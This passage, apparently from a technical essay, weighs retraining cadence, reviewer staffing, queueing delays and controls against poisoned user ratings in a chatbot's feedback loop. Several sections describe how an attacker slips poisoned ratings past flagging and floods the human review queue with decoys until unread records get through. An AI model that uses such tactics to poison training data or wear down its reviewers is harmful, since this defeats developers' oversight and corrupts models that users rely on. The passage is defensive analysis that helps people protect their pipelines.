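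Late labels can reduce accuracy more when the data is changing over time. In *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on a stream of photos whose correct locations arrived late. Accuracy fell from 20.2% with no delay to 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. About half of that drop occurred with a delay of 10 steps, and extra computation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Each step was a batch of 128 photos, so these delays can't be converted into hours.

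The most helpful method was training on the older labelled photos that most resembled the newest unlabelled ones. A developer with a backlog could similarly try prioritizing released ratings whose prompts resemble current ones.

Results from recommendation systems show how delaying updates by hours or days affects performance. ByteDance's *Monolith* (2022) reports a simulation on advertising data, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a clicked advert above an unclicked one. The model scored about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% with hourly updates and 79.80% with half-hourly updates. Updating every five hours therefore gave roughly two thirds of the gain from half-hourly updates. In *X-split Argus* (2026), a newer advertising model lost about 0.05 percentage points of its advantage over the existing system for each day without training.

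Even small losses like these can matter to a large business. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites industry studies in which a 0.1% drop in accuracy could mean millions in lost revenue. Recommendation systems depend on new videos and adverts, so they probably lose more from a day's delay than an assistant that explains history does.

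### How many people 5,000 flags need

At one minute each, 5,000 flags take 83 reviewer-hours, so finishing within five hours requires 17 people working at once. Because the loop runs day and night, including weekends, review takes 2,800 hours a week, or 70 people working 40 hours each. At the £9 (about $12) an hour that Hakimi and colleagues paid, wages alone would cost about $34,000 a week.

The one-minute assumption matches *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where people took an average of 56 to 57 seconds to judge a response. Explaining their reasoning added about five minutes. The time varies widely for other tasks. The pay and label counts in the TikTok study imply roughly 10 seconds per comment. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), comparing two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds.

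| Task | Time per record | Hours for 5,000 flags | People needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short comment | 10 seconds (estimate) | 14 | 3 |
| Judge a response | 57 seconds | 79 | 16 |
| Judge a response and explain why | About 350 seconds | 486 | 98 |
| Compare two long answers | 419 seconds | 582 | 117 |

The invented example generates 168,000 flags a week, but real annotation teams work on a much smaller scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 preference labels a week.

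Reviewers might also find nothing in those 83 hours, because only 17 of the attacker's 200 ratings are flagged. In a small blind study by Duan and colleagues, three annotators examined 120 pairs of images that contained hidden poison. As a group, they marked one pair as anomalous, and no annotator marked more than nine.

Tightening the threshold to a 1% false positive rate removes most of the review work. The same detector then produces about 1,000 flags, which four people can read in time, but it catches six poisoned ratings instead of 17. Running batch tests first is a much better use of reviewers' time when the tests identify the right topic, because one person can then read that topic's 42 flags in 42 minutes.

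### Why queues grow so quickly

Suppose that flags arrive at random at an average rate *a*, and one reviewer finishes them at an average rate *m*. If review times also vary randomly in the standard way, the average time from a flag's arrival to its decision is

*W* = 1/(*m* − *a*).

For a reviewer who averages one record a minute, *m* is 60 an hour.

| Load | Flags per hour | Average time to a decision |
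|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Near 0 | 1 minute |
| 50% | 30 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 54 | 10 minutes |
| 99% | 59.4 | 100 minutes |

The time to clear a flag grows tenfold at 90% load and a hundredfold at 99% because the reviewer has little spare capacity. Flags sometimes arrive in bunches, and a reviewer who was idle an hour earlier cannot use that time to clear them. At 99% load, clearing even a small bunch takes a long time. At 100%, the average wait grows without limit.

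Flags are decided sooner when reviewers share a queue. The 17 people in the example can read 1,020 flags an hour and receive 1,000, a load of 98%. If the flags arrive steadily, the average time to a decision is about four minutes. But if each review takes 65 seconds instead of 60, the team falls behind by about 1,400 flags a day. If the detector runs only once, on the finished batch, all 5,000 flags arrive together and the last one waits almost five hours.

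The single-reviewer formula fits best when only one person can judge a subject, such as medical claims or security code. A developer may have plenty of general reviewers and still wait days for that specialist.

Average speed can be misleading too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse workplaces where AI speeds up most tasks but some errors return later as extra work. Their formula for the average wait before a review starts is

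*W*q = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × *s*,

where ρ is the load, *s* the average time per task and *c* the standard deviation of task times divided by their average.

Suppose an AI summary cuts the reading time to 20 seconds, but 1% of records later need an hour's investigation by the same reviewer. The average time per record falls from 60 seconds to 56. But with 54 flags an hour, the average wait before a review starts rises from 9 minutes to about 103, because each investigation delays every record behind it. An AI assistant needs to reduce the reviewer's total workload, including the investigations its mistakes cause.

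### When the queue overflows

A developer whose reviewers fall behind can release the unread records into training, drop them or keep holding them.

Releasing unread records keeps the schedule but removes the protection of the review gate. This can also happen without a formal decision. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the rational response to a long queue is to check fewer items and spend less time on each. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a developer should monitor time per review as well as queue length. If reviewers drop from 60 seconds per record to 15 in a busy week, they are probably letting records through almost unread.

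Dropping records keeps the remaining data fresh. When Li, Ling and colleagues discarded surplus attempts at mathematics problems, average accuracy recovered from 36.3% to 41.3%. Discarding attempts by age alone gave only 39.2%, perhaps because it removed too many long attempts at hard problems. Their system could also generate new attempts, but a developer can't regenerate a user's honest opinion. Dropping feedback can also change what a model learns from the remaining data. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators shifted average harm ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

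Holding records preserves the data, but it is older by the time it is used for training. The average wait equals the number of records in the queue divided by the rate at which they leave (Little's law). With a steady backlog of 10,000 flagged records and 1,000 decisions an hour, the average wait is ten hours, or two five-hour training cycles.

*SARC* (2026) proposes that when an AI agent needs permission to act and no reviewer can answer in time, the system should refuse the action by default. The equivalent for feedback is to leave unread records out of training but keep them in storage. This is the safest default against poisoning. The developer should still read a random sample of the excluded records to see whose feedback is missing from training.

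### Flooding the queue on purpose

An attacker can cause an overflow by sending records that the detector is certain to flag. *DDoD Dual Denial of Decision Attacks on Human AI Teams* describes the general strategy of exhausting the people in a human-AI team. The 17 reviewers have time for only 100 extra flags per cycle. If an attacker adds 1,000 decoys per cycle, the backlog grows by 900 flags each cycle, or more than 4,000 a day.

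An attacker can fill the human review queue with decoys. If the developer then releases unread records, poisoned ones are more likely to get through. If the developer drops or holds unread records instead, the attacker can suppress honest feedback in the same queue.

More reviewers would help only for a while, because hiring adds capacity at a steady rate at best, while submissions can multiply. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument about patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit AI-written work, and recommends putting a price on reviewers' time.

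A quota on each account can make it harder to flood the review queue with decoys. Charging people to rate a chatbot would also do this, but it would drive most of them away. If each account can place two records in the queue per cycle, 1,000 decoys require 500 accounts. The developer can also put flags from new accounts in a separate queue so that a flood of them does not delay the rest, group near-identical decoys, and reserve some reviewer time for topics that the batch tests identify. None of these measures stops an attacker with many old accounts, but they increase the effort a flood requires.

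### The controls compared

The table covers one five-hour cycle of the invented example. The entries are estimates, except for figures calculated earlier. "Blocks" means that data or a checkpoint must wait for the control.

| Control | Computing | Reviewer hours | Added delay | Clean data lost | Blocks or runs beside the cycle | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing and logging | Seconds | None | Seconds | None | Blocks briefly | Dishonest ratings |
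| Provenance checks | Low | A few, for failed checks | Minutes | Ratings with lost or expired receipts | Blocks | Real accounts that vote dishonestly |
| Batch tests | Low | Depends on the number of alarms | Minutes | None, unless the developer drops a topic | Runs beside; can block one topic | Small, slow or well-disguised attacks |
| Record scoring | Low to high | None for scoring alone | Minutes | 5% if it deletes flags | Blocks if it filters | Over 90% of the poison in the example |
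| Contributor scoring and caps | Low | Few | Minutes | 60% with a cap of two ratings | Blocks | Attackers with many accounts |
| Trial training | At least one extra training run | Few | Up to several hours | None | Blocks if training waits for the result | Effects that nobody tests for |
| Record review | Low | 83 for every flag | Up to five hours, if fully staffed | Honest ratings that reviewers reject | Blocks flagged records | Poison that looks normal |
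| Checkpoint approval | Test runs | Several | Hours to days | None | Blocks the release | Behaviour that nobody tries |

The controls in the table that add the least delay and computing are the ones to adopt first, since a fast loop can run all of them. The cap of two ratings takes little computing but discards a lot of data.

Caching can reduce the computing cost of testing checkpoints. Saberidokht reports in *From weeks to a day* that more than half of the outputs from Airbnb's candidate models were identical. The company stores each judgement and reuses it when a new candidate gives the same output. This also removes some random variation. The same AI judge had drifted by about 1% between runs on one dataset, which is large compared with real improvements of only 1% to 3%.

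### Three designs for the same product

Suppose the developer in the invented example is choosing between three designs. The first retrains every five hours, deletes flagged ratings and relies on automatic tests. The second retrains daily and quarantines flagged ratings, which four people each spend six hours a day reading. The third keeps the same quarantine but retrains weekly, and a person spends up to two days examining each checkpoint before release.

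| | Five-hour loop | Daily loop | Weekly loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per update | 100,200 | About 480,000 | About 3.4 million |
| Share from one burst of 200 poisoned votes | 0.2% | 0.04% | 0.006% |
| Average age of ratings when training starts | 2.5 hours | 12 hours | 3.5 days |
| Reading per week | None | 168 hours | 168 hours, plus approval |
| Flags that people read | None | 6% | 6% |
| Honest ratings left out | 5% | About 4.7% | About 4.7% |
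| Checkpoints trained in three days | 14 | 3 | At most 1 |

The five-hour loop would probably train on the attacker's votes. Deleting flagged votes removes only 17 of the 200, and a batch test strict enough to run without human review misses the small rise in approval.

In the daily loop, reviewers can investigate weaker signals, such as a 40% jump in ratings on one topic. They can read only 1,440 of the day's 24,000 flags, so they will reach this one only if the topic ranks near the top of their list. They can then hold all 700 ratings before training begins.

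The weekly loop dilutes the burst of poisoned ratings, but this protects the model only if their share of the training data matters more than their number. Dilution can also hide the attack from the detectors, because 200 extra ratings add just over 1% to the topic's normal 16,800 a week. The developer should keep testing each five-hour batch separately even when the model trains once a week.

For this product, the daily loop looks like the best compromise. It gives people time to review the feedback before training and probably leaves the model only slightly less up to date. The best choice would be different for a recommendation system with new items every minute, or for a medical assistant whose mistakes could injure someone.

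### When fast loops are safer, and when slow ones are

The case for a fast loop is that the developer can find and correct problems sooner. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempt by the model to exploit its reward becomes a "bug report" for improving the training system. This works less well for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery.

A fast loop can still include human checks. Airbnb fixes specific faults by training a small set of extra weights, which takes under an hour on one graphics processor. The patch has to pass a regression test, and people review outputs the system is uncertain about. The company then releases the patch to a small group, with automatic rollback. The whole process takes a day or less. Saberidokht cites research suggesting that such patches can reliably incorporate only a few hundred corrections, so this method suits a known fault better than a whole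 cycle of ratings.

A slow loop can help because harm can otherwise spread before anyone checks for it. Duan and colleagues found that the effect of a slightly poisoned reward model can grow as training repeatedly rewards the attacker's concept. A weekly schedule prevents this only if it also means fewer training steps between checks, because the effect can also build up within one long training run. Slow releases also give an attacker fewer chances to observe an update and adjust the next batch of poisoned feedback.

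A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose that one harmful batch arrives each week, and that the checks before release catch a share *c* of such batches. If users notice the rest after *D* hours and the developer needs another *F* hours to fix the model, the expected time that users spend with a harmful model is

(1 − *c*)(*D* + *F*).

We assume that the fast loop catches 20% of harmful batches and needs five hours for a fix, and that the slow loop catches 80%.

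| Situation | Fast loop | Slow loop |
|---|---|---|
| Users notice in 12 hours; the slow loop's fix waits a week for the next release | 14 hours | 36 hours |
| Users notice in 12 hours; the slow loop can roll back in 24 hours | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| Users notice after 30 days; the slow loop can roll back in 24 hours | 580 hours | 149 hours |

The fast loop is better when users notice problems quickly and the slow loop has no emergency repair. This may be true of a coding assistant whose mistakes stop programs from running. The slow loop is better when it can roll back quickly and its checks catch much more. Its advantage in hours grows when users are slow to notice the harm, as with a false medical claim or a hidden backdoor.

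The value of waiting also depends on whether it produces new evidence. If investigators need three days to link the attacker's accounts, training only once a week may give them time to remove the votes first. But if the only sign of poisoning will be the trained model's strange answers about an animal, holding the data for a week reveals nothing, and it would be better to spend that time on a release to a few users.
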